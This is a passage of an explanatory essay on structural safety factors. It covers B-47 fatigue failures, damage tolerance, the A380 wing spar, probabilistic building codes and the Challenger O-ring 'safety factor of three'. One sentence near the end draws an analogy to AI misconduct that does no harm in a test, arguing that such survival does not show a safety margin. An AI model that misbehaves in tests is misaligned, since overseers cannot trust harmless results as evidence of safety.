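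The US Air Force learned this from the Boeing B-47, a jet bomber designed to fly high. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the Air Force accepted the airplane based on a static test in 1950 and a later survey of its flight loads. It never specified a service life. The demands on the airplane then grew, according to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*. Its maximum weight rose from 125,000 pounds in the first model to 206,700 in the last. In late 1957 crews began to practice low-level attacks in which they pulled up sharply to toss a nuclear bomb at the target, and they flew much more in the rough air near the ground.

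On March 13, 1958, two B-47s broke up in separate accidents. Two more were lost within a month, and fatigue caused all four losses. The airplanes had flown between about 1,130 and 2,420 hours. The Air Force immediately restricted the speed, weight and maneuvers of uninspected airplanes, which reduced the demand on them. Mechanics then drilled out suspect bolt holes to remove cracked metal and fitted larger bolts. By June 1959 they had worked on more than 1,600 airplanes.

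The Air Force also had three complete B-47s tested for fatigue. Boeing's airframe failed in the upper fuselage after about a month, and Douglas's failed in the same place a month later. After repairs, all three airframes failed in the lower wing. The static test had found none of these weak points, because the part that breaks first under one large load isn't necessarily the part that cracks first under thousands of small ones. Engineers therefore can't infer a structure's fatigue margin from its static margin, or the reverse.

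These events led to the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, which the Air Force began in 1958 and still runs. It required fatigue tests as well as static ones, set design lives in flight hours and landings, and recorded the loads that airplanes met in service. In an early test of the F-105D fighter, a frame that held the wings failed at less than 20% of one lifetime, when it was required to last four lifetimes. Keeping the load records up to date was harder. In a history of Air Force structural failures, Lincoln describes how the training command changed the way it flew the T-38 trainer without telling the maintenance engineers. They therefore didn't change the inspection intervals, and one of the airplanes later failed.

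### Alternative load paths

Under safe life, engineers who allow fully for scatter may also have to retire expensive structure very early, when most of it is still sound. In the late 1950s designers of civil airliners therefore turned to fail-safe structures, which have alternative load paths. If one part breaks, the parts around it can carry the load until someone notices the damage and repairs it.

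The Comet had a little of this protection by accident. In G-ALYR, a frame riveted to the skin delayed one crack for more than 1,800 cycles when the crack ran into a rivet hole. But the frames had notches where lengthwise stiffeners passed through. Wanhill and colleagues cite a later analysis by the engineer Tom Swift, who found that the cabin could have survived a long, obvious crack midway between the notches, but not one along the line of the notches. The cabin needed extra straps along that line to stop cracks.

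An alternative load path helps only if someone finds the broken part in time. After the first path fails, the second carries more load and wears out faster. Lincoln says the Air Force learned from a 1973 F-4 accident in Nevada that a structure isn't fail-safe without inspections designed to find the first break before the second path fails. The parts may also be wearing out together, so that neighboring parts are already cracked when they have to take the extra load. Some parts, such as landing gear, are difficult to duplicate, so airlines still retire them at the end of a safe life. When one part breaks and its neighbor holds, people can mistake this for proof of spare strength, as happened with the seals on the Space Shuttle Challenger.

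### Damage tolerance

In December 1969 an F-111 lost a wing on a training flight, and both crew members died. The failure began at a forging flaw in a steel wing fitting, which every inspection during production had missed. A safe life calculated for sound metal could not protect against a flaw present from the start. The Air Force adopted damage tolerance for its new aircraft between 1972 and 1974, and civil rules followed in 1978.

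Damage tolerance means designing a structure on the assumption that it has cracks from the first day, and showing that inspectors will find them before they become dangerous. Engineers estimate the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, the largest that the structure can bear, and the number of flights a crack takes to grow from one size to the other. The interval between inspections must be shorter than that number of flights.

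The crack in the earlier table took 794 cycles to grow from 0.20 to 6.25 inches. To have two chances of catching it, inspectors would have to look about every 400 flights. Cracks in G-ALYU grew about four times as fast, because its test included wing loads, so the interval would drop to about 100 flights. If inspectors could find the crack only once it reached the frame, at 4.4 inches, they would have 94 flights left at the slower rate and perhaps 24 at the faster one. Inspection could hardly have made the original Comet practical. De Havilland proposed thicker skin and redesigned windows, which would lower the stress and make cracks rarer and slower to grow.

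Under this approach, engineers now have to show static strength for a damaged structure as well as a new one. The method also depends on people doing the inspections. TU Delft gives the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its upper fuselage when many small cracks in its joints linked up. Boeing had advised the airline to inspect those joints, but the airline hadn't done so.

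European rules now combine the methods. Until the manufacturer finishes its full-scale fatigue test, EASA limits each airplane to half as many flights as the test airframe has completed. This limit protects the fleet only if the test airframe is representative. De Havilland's test reached 18,000 cycles, so the rule would have allowed each Comet 9,000 flights, but both Comets broke up long before that.

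### Cracks in a wing that had met the strength rules

The A380 had all these protections. Its wing narrowly fell short in the static test, and regulators accepted the reinforced wing as strong enough. During the fatigue test, cracks then appeared in the front spar, a main beam of the wing, in a version with a reinforcing strap. The cracks started at the holes that attached the strap, much as the Comet's had started at the rivets around its windows.

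EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2014), a revision of an order from May 2012, requires airlines to inspect the affected spars before an airplane has made 3,074 flights, and then at least every 1,250 flights. If inspectors find a crack, the airline must use a method approved by Airbus to repair it before the next flight. Airbus later redesigned the strap and changed its alloy, and airlines that fit the new strap can stop these inspections.

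The strength requirement applied to a new, uncracked wing. How long the wing would keep its strength was a separate question, and the answer for this spar came from a different airframe, years after the A380 was certified.

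## Building codes: from one safety factor to a target probability of failure

A factor of safety compares one load with one strength, but both vary. Some winters bring more snow than others, one batch of steel is weaker than the next, and a designer can't know exactly how much weight an office floor will eventually hold. Two structures can therefore have the same factor of safety and very different chances of collapse.

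Building codes used to rely on a single cautious safety factor. Most now apply separate factors to different loads and different kinds of failure, which engineers chose so that the calculated probability of failure is close to a target. Aircraft designers have mostly kept their single factor of 1.5, and engineers and philosophers still argue about which method is the better guide to safety.

### One factor on stress

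Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the first recorded use of the term "factor of safety" to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. Building codes later used the factor to set a limit on stress. American rules for steel buildings, for example, long allowed a bar in tension to be stressed to at most 60% of its yield stress, which gives a safety factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

A single safety factor treats all loads alike. Suppose two steel beams each carry 100 kN. The first holds up a concrete roof, with 80 kN of dead load (the weight of the building itself) and 20 kN of live load (people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes). The second holds up a dance floor, with 20 kN of dead load and 80 kN of live load. Under a factor of 1.67, both beams must be able to bear 167 kN. But the crowd could be much heavier than expected, while the concrete will weigh roughly what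 was calculated from the drawings.

The method works even worse when loads oppose each other. If a light roof weighs 100 kN and a storm lifts it with a force of 100 kN, the forces cancel and the calculated stress in the anchor bolts is zero. Multiplying that by the safety factor of 1.67 adds no margin. If the uplift turns out to be 10% greater, the bolts have to resist 10 kN that the calculation didn't include.

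### The reliability index

Engineers compare structures with varying loads and strengths by means of the reliability index. This is the mean gap between strength and load, divided by the standard deviation of that gap, which measures how widely the gap scatters around its mean. Verderaime (1992), in *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, derives the index for the simplest case, in which load and strength are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

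1. Subtract the load from the strength. The structure fails if the gap is less than zero.
2. The mean gap is the mean strength minus the mean load.
3. Because load and strength vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add up to the square of the gap's standard deviation.
4. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the probability of failure is the share of its bell curve that lies below zero. That share depends only on how many standard deviations lie between zero and the mean gap.

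The number of standard deviations is the index:

index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(SD of strength² + SD of load²)

An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 2.3%, an index of 3 to 0.13%, and an index of 4 to 0.003%.

Now take two structures with the same mean load of 100 and the same mean strength of 150, in any unit of force:

| | Less scatter | More scatter |
|---|---|---|
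| SD of load | 10 | 20 |
| SD of strength | 15 | 22.5 |
| SD of the gap | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| Reliability index | 50 ÷ 18.0 = 2.77 | 50 ÷ 30.1 = 1.66 |
| Probability of failure | about 0.3% | about 5% |

The ratio of the means is 1.5 both times, but the second structure is about 17 times as likely to fail. If its scatter stayed the same, its mean strength would have to rise to about 183 to match the first. (This 1.5 isn't the aircraft factor, which compares a low-end strength with the greatest expected load. An airplane's mean strength is a much larger multiple of its mean load.)

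The result also depends on the assumption that load and strength are independent. If the more heavily loaded structures tend to be weaker, perhaps because the windiest sites are also the most corrosive, failure is more likely. A correlation of −0.5 between load and strength lowers the first structure's index from 2.77 to 2.29 and raises its probability of failure to about 1.1%.

The calculation also works in reverse. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, shows that a required reliability and a known scatter together determine the safety factor. If the strength is fixed and only the load varies normally, then

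ratio of strength to mean load = 1 + (SD of load ÷ mean load) × index.

A failure probability of one in a million corresponds to a reliability index of 4.75. To reach that index, the ratio of capacity to mean load has to be 1.24 if the load scatters by 5% and 1.95 if it scatters by 20%.

### From Freudenthal to the Eurocodes

In the 1940s the engineer Alfred Freudenthal began to argue that structural safety should be based on probability. He thought it absurd to keep refining stress analysis if engineers then compared the results with material values divided by "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors" (quoted by Elishakoff). A later paper, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, argues that because load and strength both vary, their ratio does too, so a single value of the safety factor has no engineering meaning except as the middle of a distribution. The paper concludes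 that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor.

In 1955, the Soviet Union became the first country to base its building rules on limit states, drawing on research by N. S. Streletzki. A limit state is a condition beyond which a structure no longer does its job, such as collapse or excessive sagging, and engineers check each one separately. The rules also replaced the single safety factor with separate factors for loads and materials.

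British and American engineers set up committees on structural safety soon after the Second World War, and these reported in 1955 and 1956. According to Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), each committee had at least one member with a background in aircraft design, because wartime work on aircraft had shown that engineers could treat loads and material strengths statistically. Aviation therefore helped start this reform, although it did not adopt it for its own main safety factor.

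Galambos's research led to what American engineers call load and resistance factor design, where "resistance" means strength. The American Institute of Steel Construction published its first specification of this kind in 1986. In Europe, the 2002 standard EN 1990 set out a common basis for all the Eurocodes, which cover concrete, steel, timber and other materials.

In the American version, the engineer multiplies each load by its own factor, adds the results, and checks that the total does not exceed the nominal strength times a strength factor. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, list the usual values for steel buildings. Dead load gets 1.2, live load gets 1.6, and the strength of a beam in bending gets 0.9. The two beams from earlier now need different strengths:

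roof beam: (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) ÷ 0.9 = 142 kN

dance floor beam: (1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 80) ÷ 0.9 = 169 kN

The old rule required 167 kN for both. The roof beam can now be about 15% weaker, while the dance floor beam has to be slightly stronger.

The strength factor depends on how a part would fail. For a steel bar in tension, it is 0.9 for permanent stretching and 0.75 for tearing at the bolt holes. Suppose a bar would begin to stretch permanently at 200 kN and tear at 230 kN. Applying the factors gives 0.9 × 200 = 180 kN for stretching and 0.75 × 230 = 172.5 kN for tearing, so tearing sets the limit even though it takes a larger force.

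The newer method also handles opposing loads better. When wind pushes up on a roof, the engineer counts only 90% of the roof's weight, because that weight resists the uplift. The bolts on the 100 kN roof would then have to hold down 10 kN.

### Where the targets came from

The code writers started from existing designs rather than from an acceptable number of deaths. They calculated the reliability indices of structures designed under the old codes, which experience suggested were safe enough and affordable, and chose new factors that gave similar indices with less variation. Engineers call this calibration. For American steel buildings, it led to a target index of 3.0 for members such as beams and columns and 4.5 for the connectors between them. The higher target for connectors makes sense because extra bolts are cheap and a steel beam that bends gives more warning than a joint that snaps.

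Calibration takes a lot of work. Engineers first define the structures the code will cover and the ways those structures can fail. They choose a target, decide which checks matter most often, and pick a measure of how far designs miss the target, such as the average squared difference between their reliability indices and the target index. Then they try sets of factors, starting with the simplest, until one comes close enough. Larsen and Raju report that the research for steel buildings took seven years.

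The target therefore came from existing practice, much as the aircraft factor of 1.5 did. The new codes' main improvement is more consistent reliability. STRUCTURE magazine's *Operational, Redundancy, and Ductility Factors for Bridge Structures* (2020), which defends the American bridge code, argues that reliability under the older codes varied so much that some designs were wasteful and others questionable.

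The codes now set different target probabilities of failure for different buildings. In the American load standard ASCE 7, the target depends on how much harm a collapse would do, whether it would be sudden, and whether it would spread. EN 1990 uses three classes based on the consequences of failure.

| Structure | Target index over 50 years | Calculated probability of failure over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
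| US: low risk to life, failure neither sudden nor spreading | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Europe: low consequences, such as farm buildings | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Europe: ordinary, such as homes and offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Europe: high consequences, such as grandstands | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| US: essential facilities, sudden and spreading failure | 4.5 | 1 in 290,000 |

A reliability index has little meaning without the period it covers. EN 1990 also gives a one-year target of 4.7 for ordinary buildings, which requires nearly the same level of safety as 3.8 over 50 years. An index of 4.7 means about 1.3 failures per million buildings in a year, or about 65 per million over 50 years, close to the 72 per million that an index of 3.8 implies.

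### NASA's model of the aircraft factor

The FAA's factor of 1.5 is not based on a target probability of failure, and NASA had not set a target for structural failure either when Larsen and Raju wrote. Zipay and colleagues nevertheless offer a simple model of how a lower factor would change the risk. They assume that loads follow a normal distribution, that the limit load is a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean, and that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. To find the probability of failure, they multiply the number of standard deviations by the factor of safety and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution.

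NASA often places the limit load for crewed spacecraft at 3 standard deviations. A factor of 1.5 then puts failure at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 standard deviations:

| Factor of safety | Standard deviations to failure | Probability that the load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 88 in a million |

Reducing the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of the structural weight, by an old rule of thumb, but makes failure about four times as likely.

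The probabilities themselves are less reliable. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 is correct only if the average load is zero, but an airliner's wings carry 1 g in level flight. Suppose the load factor has a mean of 1 g and the limit of 2.5 g is 3 standard deviations above it, so one standard deviation is 0.5 g. A factor of 1.5 then puts failure at 3.75 g, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 3.5 g, or 5.0 standard deviations. The probabilities of failure are now about 0.02 and 0.3 in a million. Both are far lower than before, but reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 now makes failure 15 times as likely instead of four times.

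Zipay and colleagues say that nobody should treat the chart as the only indicator of reliability, because many other things affect it. They suggest that the model may overstate the risk, since real structures usually have some strength to spare. But the A380's wing broke at 1.45 times limit load in its test. Some dangerous loads also don't belong to the distribution at all. Their list of airliners that broke up in flight includes a Lauda Air Boeing 767, lost with 223 people in 1991 after a thrust reverser deployed by accident and caused a load that no study of gusts or normal maneuvers would have predicted.

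### How far the calculated probabilities can be trusted

Supporters of probabilistic design say that it lets engineers compare structures and put material where it adds the most safety. The two structures with a ratio of 1.5 support this view, because one is 17 times as likely to fail as the other and the ratio alone doesn't show it. Galambos also objected that the old steel rules treated a building that would collapse after losing one member the same as a building that would suffer only local damage. Probabilistic design can set a different target index for each.

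But the calculated probability is very sensitive to small errors. Verderaime's example had a mean strength of 47,000 psi, a mean stress of 30,700 psi (a ratio of 1.53), and a calculated failure probability of 1 in 10,000. If the true mean strength is 10% lower, the probability rises to 1 in 250. A similar error in either standard deviation raises it only to a few in 10,000. He concluded that engineers who want to be sure of 1 in 10,000 should aim for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, which in effect adds a safety factor to the probability.

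The shape of the distribution is harder to check. Hansson points out that tests of materials often provide too little data to distinguish between two plausible curves, which may agree near the middle and differ greatly in the tails. Larsen and Raju give a version of the index for loads and strengths that follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards high values:

index = ln(mean strength ÷ mean load) ÷ √(scatter of strength² + scatter of load²),

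where scatter is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose load and strength each scatter by 10%. With means of 100 and 150, the normal curve gives a failure probability of 0.28% and the lognormal curve 0.21%, so the choice hardly matters. With means of 100 and 200, they give about 4 in a million and 0.5 in a million, which differ by a factor of eight. Engineers would need to test an enormous number of specimens to find out which is right.

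This problem affects comparisons between structures less than it affects the probabilities themselves. For the two structures that each have a ratio of 1.5, the lognormal formula gives failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 5%, so the second still looks much worse. If engineers use the same conventions for both, they can usually rank them correctly even if each probability is wrong.

To decide how much a stronger building is worth, an engineer has to multiply the probability of collapse by its cost, so an eightfold error in the probability produces an eightfold error in the benefit. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two codes that are about equally justifiable can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. Engineers need only a sound comparison to move steel from overbuilt parts to weak ones, but to calculate the ideal amount of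 steel they need the true probability of collapse, which they rarely have.

The calculations also leave out most mistakes. Verderaime writes that investigations trace most structural failures to avoidable lapses in analysis and reasoning. Larsen and Raju describe the target in a code as the desired reliability of error-free structures. A target of 1 in 14,000 is therefore a poor forecast of how many real buildings will collapse, though it can still work well for designing them consistently.

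### What a fixed factor protects against

Defenders of fixed factors argue that extra strength also protects against problems nobody has included in a calculation. Hansson bases this argument on decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they don't, as in choosing between two dinner parties. According to the standard accounts he cites, safety factors compensate for unexpectedly high loads, poor materials, imperfect theories of failure, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the first two. Hansson argues that the other three are largely uncertainties about whether the calculation itself is right, which engineers can't easily account for within that same calculation.

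Raju and colleagues disagree about what the factor is for, and list poor understanding of how a structure fails among the things it isn't designed to cover. Extra strength can still help with some surprises. Two Airbus tail fins survived rudder reversals that the rules didn't cover, but the fin of Flight 587 broke under a larger load of the same kind. The Comet's extra strength didn't help once its cabin had cracked.

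A fixed factor therefore protects against surprises that have the same effect as a moderately higher load or a moderately weaker structure. Verderaime describes a commercial computer program that underestimated stress by 33%, which contributed to a failure. If the program reported two-thirds of the true stress, the part was under about 1.5 times the stress its designers expected, and that error alone would have used up a factor of 1.5.

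Either method would provide some of this protection, since a steel beam of a given thickness is equally strong whether the designer used a fixed factor or a target index to choose that thickness. The methods differ most when the data improve. In the earlier example, the structure had a mean load of 100, a mean strength of 150 and an index of 2.77. If better measurements and manufacturing halve both standard deviations, to 5 and 7.5, a designer who keeps the same index can reduce the mean strength to 125, and the calculated probability of failure is still 0.3%.

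Suppose something outside the model then adds 30 to every load. The original structure would fail about 13% of the time and the lighter one about 71%, although the two were equally safe by the probabilistic calculation. An engineer using a fixed ratio of 1.5 would have kept the extra strength, but the extra steel would probably look wasteful as long as nothing unexpected happened.

A probabilist can answer that the model should have included its own possible errors. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, says that a Bayesian approach, which lets engineers assign probabilities to their own lack of knowledge, should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty. Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the structure has a 10% chance of failing. The total is then about 0.01 × 0.1,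 or 1 in 1,000, and the original one in a million adds almost nothing to it. This is the right way to reason, but the 1% and the 10% are both guesses, and making them takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a safety factor. Vrouwenvelder notes that in practice engineers still add other protections, such as robust design.

Hansson makes a similar point with an imaginary ship. Its builder calculates that the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson says a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. This argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are fairly cheap and help in many kinds of accident, but less persuasive as a general rule. It would justify almost any precaution, and engineers have to decide when to stop adding them.

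*Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) compares engineering with toxicology, where scientists also use safety factors but apparently developed them without contact with engineers. Toxicologists commonly divide a dose that is harmless to animals by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. The paper separates variability, which more data can describe, from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Both fields use the same kind of number for both problems, which makes it hard to tell how much to reduce a factor when better data become available.

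In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, the philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They recommend probabilistic analysis for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but say that in most applications it can't give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat safety factors as practical methods for making decisions, which leaves open whether they give the best answer in any particular case.

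Elishakoff suspects that safety factors partly serve as personal insurance for design companies, and the publisher's description of his *Safety Factors and Reliability* (2004) warns that they can create a false feeling of security. But he too wants to use probability to set the factors, not to abolish them. Where data are scarce, his *Essay on reliability index, probabilistic interpretation of safety factor* (1991) recommends convex models, which give uncertain quantities bounds instead of probabilities. Engineers can then design for the worst combination within those bounds.

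Galambos had already called the pure versions of both methods "idealized extremes", one assuming that nothing can be described statistically and the other that everything can. Modern building codes fall between them. They base their factors on probabilities where engineers have data, and on judgment and past practice where they don't.

Acar, Kale and Haftka found that aircraft certification tests reduce the calculated probability of failure by correcting errors in the model. The tests help most when safety factors are low and when most of the uncertainty comes from errors shared by every airplane rather than from differences between airplanes.

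### A safety factor that depends on how often a system fails

Aviation also combines safety factors with probabilities of failure, for airplanes whose computers control the loads on the structure. The A380, for example, has a load relief system that saved weight in the wing. If such a system fails, the same gust puts a greater load on the structure. Ignoring these failures would be unsafe, but requiring the full safety factor of 1.5 for every one of them would cancel much of the weight saving.

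EASA's rule CS 25.302, which dates from December 2005, makes the factor depend on probability. While the system works, the usual 1.5 applies. For the moment when it fails, the factor is 1.5 if the failure happens at least once in 100,000 flight hours, and decreases to 1.25 for a failure expected once in a billion hours. For the rest of the flight and any later flights before repair, the factor depends on the proportion of time that the airplane spends with the system broken:

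proportion of time failed = failures per hour × average hours before repair

factor of safety = 1.5 + 0.1 × log₁₀(proportion of time failed)

The safety factor is 1.5 for a system that is always broken and 1.0 for one that is broken 0.001% of the time. If the system fails more than once in 1,000 hours, the factor is 1.5 no matter how quickly mechanics repair it.

The wing fitting from the first section has a limit load of 100 kN and an ultimate load of 150 kN. In this example, its limit load rises to 125 kN when the load-relief system is broken, and the system fails once in 10,000 hours. If a warning alerts the crew and mechanics repair the system after 10 hours on average, it is broken 0.1% of the time. The factor is then 1.2, so the fitting must hold 125 × 1.2 = 150 kN and needs no extra strength. If the failure goes unnoticed for an average of 1,000 hours, the system is broken 10% of the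 time. The factor is then 1.4, and the fitting must hold 125 × 1.4 = 175 kN, which is 25 kN more than with the warning.

The FAA applied similar requirements to individual airplanes for more than twenty years before making them a general rule, Section 25.302, which took effect on September 26, 2024. The agency had first proposed simpler and sometimes stricter criteria, but manufacturers asked it to match the European rule, and it agreed that the existing formulas had provided satisfactory safety. Engineers must also check how the system behaves somewhat beyond limit conditions, because if it stops relieving the load there or makes it worse, the structure might not have the reserve strength it appears to have.

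Unlike the European rule, the FAA's rule requires manufacturers to consider any single failure, however unlikely they calculate it to be, though they can leave out combinations of failures that they show to be extremely improbable. Airbus and Bombardier wanted to exclude single failures shown to be extremely improbable as well, while Boeing supported including them. The FAA answered that excluding them would reduce safety, and cited its 1988 guidance, under which it generally doesn't accept that a single failure can be that improbable. It does let manufacturers use a calculated probability to reduce the factor of safety.

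## The Challenger seals: a safety factor claimed from damage

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had destroyed the rubber seals in a joint of its right booster rocket. Officials had judged the seals safe to fly partly because of "a safety factor of three". This number came from damage on an earlier flight, when hot gas burned a seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail.

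### Rings that should not have burned

Each booster's casing consisted of stacked steel segments. A primary rubber O-ring ran around each joint between segments, with a secondary ring in case the first failed. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. Engineers expected the pressure at ignition to push the putty toward the primary ring, compressing the air in between and forcing the ring into the gap between the steel parts. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

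In 1977 Thiokol filled a casing with water and raised the pressure to about 1.5 times that of a burning motor. The steel held, so it had a factor of safety in the ordinary sense. But the two sides of the joint bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had predicted they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA and Thiokol added thicker shims and larger rings but kept the basic joint.

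The second Shuttle flight came back with a burned ring, and others followed. (Field joints connect the booster's segments, and the nozzle joint attaches the exhaust nozzle.)

| Flight | Joint | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field | Primary ring lost 0.053 inches |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field | Primary ring lost 0.03 to 0.05 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Field | Primary ring lost a third of its radius, and soot got past it |
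| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle | Primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; secondary ring lost 0.032 inches |

A chart in the hearing papers NASA published shows erosion of the primary O-ring in 6 of 171 field joints and 16 of 57 nozzle joints.

Thiokol's leak test probably made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed. The air could blow holes in the putty, and during launch a jet of hot gas could come through a hole and burn the ring. When Thiokol raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 psi it reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could cause this, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal.

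### How one-third became three

The argument for the safety factor had three steps:

1. On flight 51-C, hot gas burned a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius.
2. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring a full radius deep before it failed.
3. A ring could therefore take three times the erosion it had met, which gave it a safety factor of three.

Here capacity is the depth of damage at which a ring stops sealing, and demand is the depth of damage in flight. The arithmetic is right, but the officials used the demand from a single flight instead of the greatest expected demand, and the damage on the next flight could easily be deeper.

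Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, gave the Rogers Commission a more careful argument. A jet of gas can burn a ring only until the space around the ring fills with gas, so there is a limit to the damage. Thiokol had put this limit at 0.090 inches. In laboratory tests, rings with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at 3,000 psi, and later tests extended this to 0.125 inches. This was a real attempt to estimate the greatest demand, but it gave a much smaller reserve than three:

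| Damage a ring could take | Erosion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One radius | One-third of a radius (51-C) | 3.0 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches (STS-2, the worst field joint) | 2.4 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.090 inches (predicted maximum) | 1.4 |
| 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches (predicted maximum) | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.171 inches (51-B nozzle joint) | 0.73 |

In March 1984 NASA approved the next flight based on the fourth ratio, which gave a reserve of less than 6%. Mulloy used the second ratio when he testified that the seals had a wide margin.

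On flight 51-B, a ring then eroded almost twice as deeply as the predicted maximum. Mulloy replied that the prediction was correct for a ring that sealed, and this one hadn't. Thiokol concluded that the leak test had missed a bad ring, so it raised the test pressure on later nozzle joints. It also extended its model to the secondary ring and predicted at most 0.075 inches of erosion there. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the field joints too.

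The secondary ring on 51-B lost 0.032 inches, which the chart describes as "only 1/4 of the estimated safe depth". By the logic of the 51-C argument, the secondary ring had a safety factor of four, although it burned only because the primary ring had failed.

### The cracked bridge

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to calling any of this a safety factor. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares the ring to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without any beam cracking or bending permanently. The designers may make the bridge strong enough for three times that load, but if the ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. Feynman writes that there was "no safety factor at all", even though the bridge is still standing.

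A factor of safety is therefore calculated from how the structure is supposed to behave. If the wing fitting from the first section cracked at its limit load, it would have failed its requirement, and nobody would calculate a reserve from the uncracked metal. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all on an ordinary flight, so the first burned ring had already failed the same kind of requirement.

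Engineers do accept some damage when they understand it. A brake pad that has lost a third of its thickness has two-thirds left, and its makers expect the wear and know why it happens and roughly how fast. Feynman makes a similar exception for deviations that engineers completely understand. But NASA and Thiokol didn't understand why some rings burned and others on the same flight did not.

### What the fitted curve left out

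They did have a mathematical model of the erosion, which Mulloy said agreed well with tests. It began with reasonable physics, by calculating how much heat a jet of gas delivers to the rubber. To turn heat into depth, the modelers fitted a straight line to data from a similar material on a logarithmic plot, which gave

erosion = constant × heat^0.58.

Under this formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by only about 50%, since 2^0.58 is about 1.5. Tripling the erosion would take more than six times the heat, which makes a safety factor of three look generous.

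But the data points were scattered around the line, some at twice its value and some at half. A ring could therefore burn twice as deeply as the formula predicted even if the heat was exactly as expected. If the heat also doubled, the erosion would be

2 × 1.5 = 3 times the original prediction,

and the whole safety factor would be gone. The heat could plausibly vary that much, because the strength of the jet depended on the holes in the putty, which nobody could predict. The scatter alone could turn the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches into 0.180, deeper than any erosion that the rings had survived in Mulloy's tests. He told the Rogers Commission that he hadn't known about the scatter.

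The calculation of the maximum also assumed that the ring sealed. As the joint opened, the rubber had to spring outward fast enough to keep the gap closed, and cold rubber does this slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol thought the secondary ring in a real joint had little chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition. A cold ring could fail this way with hardly any erosion, so the depth of erosion was the wrong quantity to measure.

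Flight 51-C had the coldest joints before Challenger, at 53°F, and much more soot got past its rings than on any other flight. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that this showed cold was dangerous. Thiokol's Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission that NASA considered the data inconclusive, partly because the next-worst soot leak in a field joint had come on one of the warmest flights.

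The managers had compared only the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about one time in 300. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

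### Survival is not a measurement of reserve

An unexplained deviation that does no harm shows that engineers have a wrong model of demand or capacity, but it doesn't measure how much capacity is in reserve. A burned ring that still sealed had more capacity than that flight demanded. To calculate a safety factor, engineers would also have to know how bad the next burn could be, and their failure to predict this one was evidence that they didn't. The same caution applies to fatigue cracks that haven't yet broken anything and to AI misconduct that happens to do no harm in a test. Boeing applied it to the 787 when it repaired and retested an airframe that had suffered unpredicted damage without breaking.

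A run of successful flights is weak evidence too. Feynman thought that about 1 in 50 solid rockets of a mature design would fail. The Shuttle had two boosters, so at that rate the chance of completing 24 flights without a booster failure would be

0.98^48 = about 38%.

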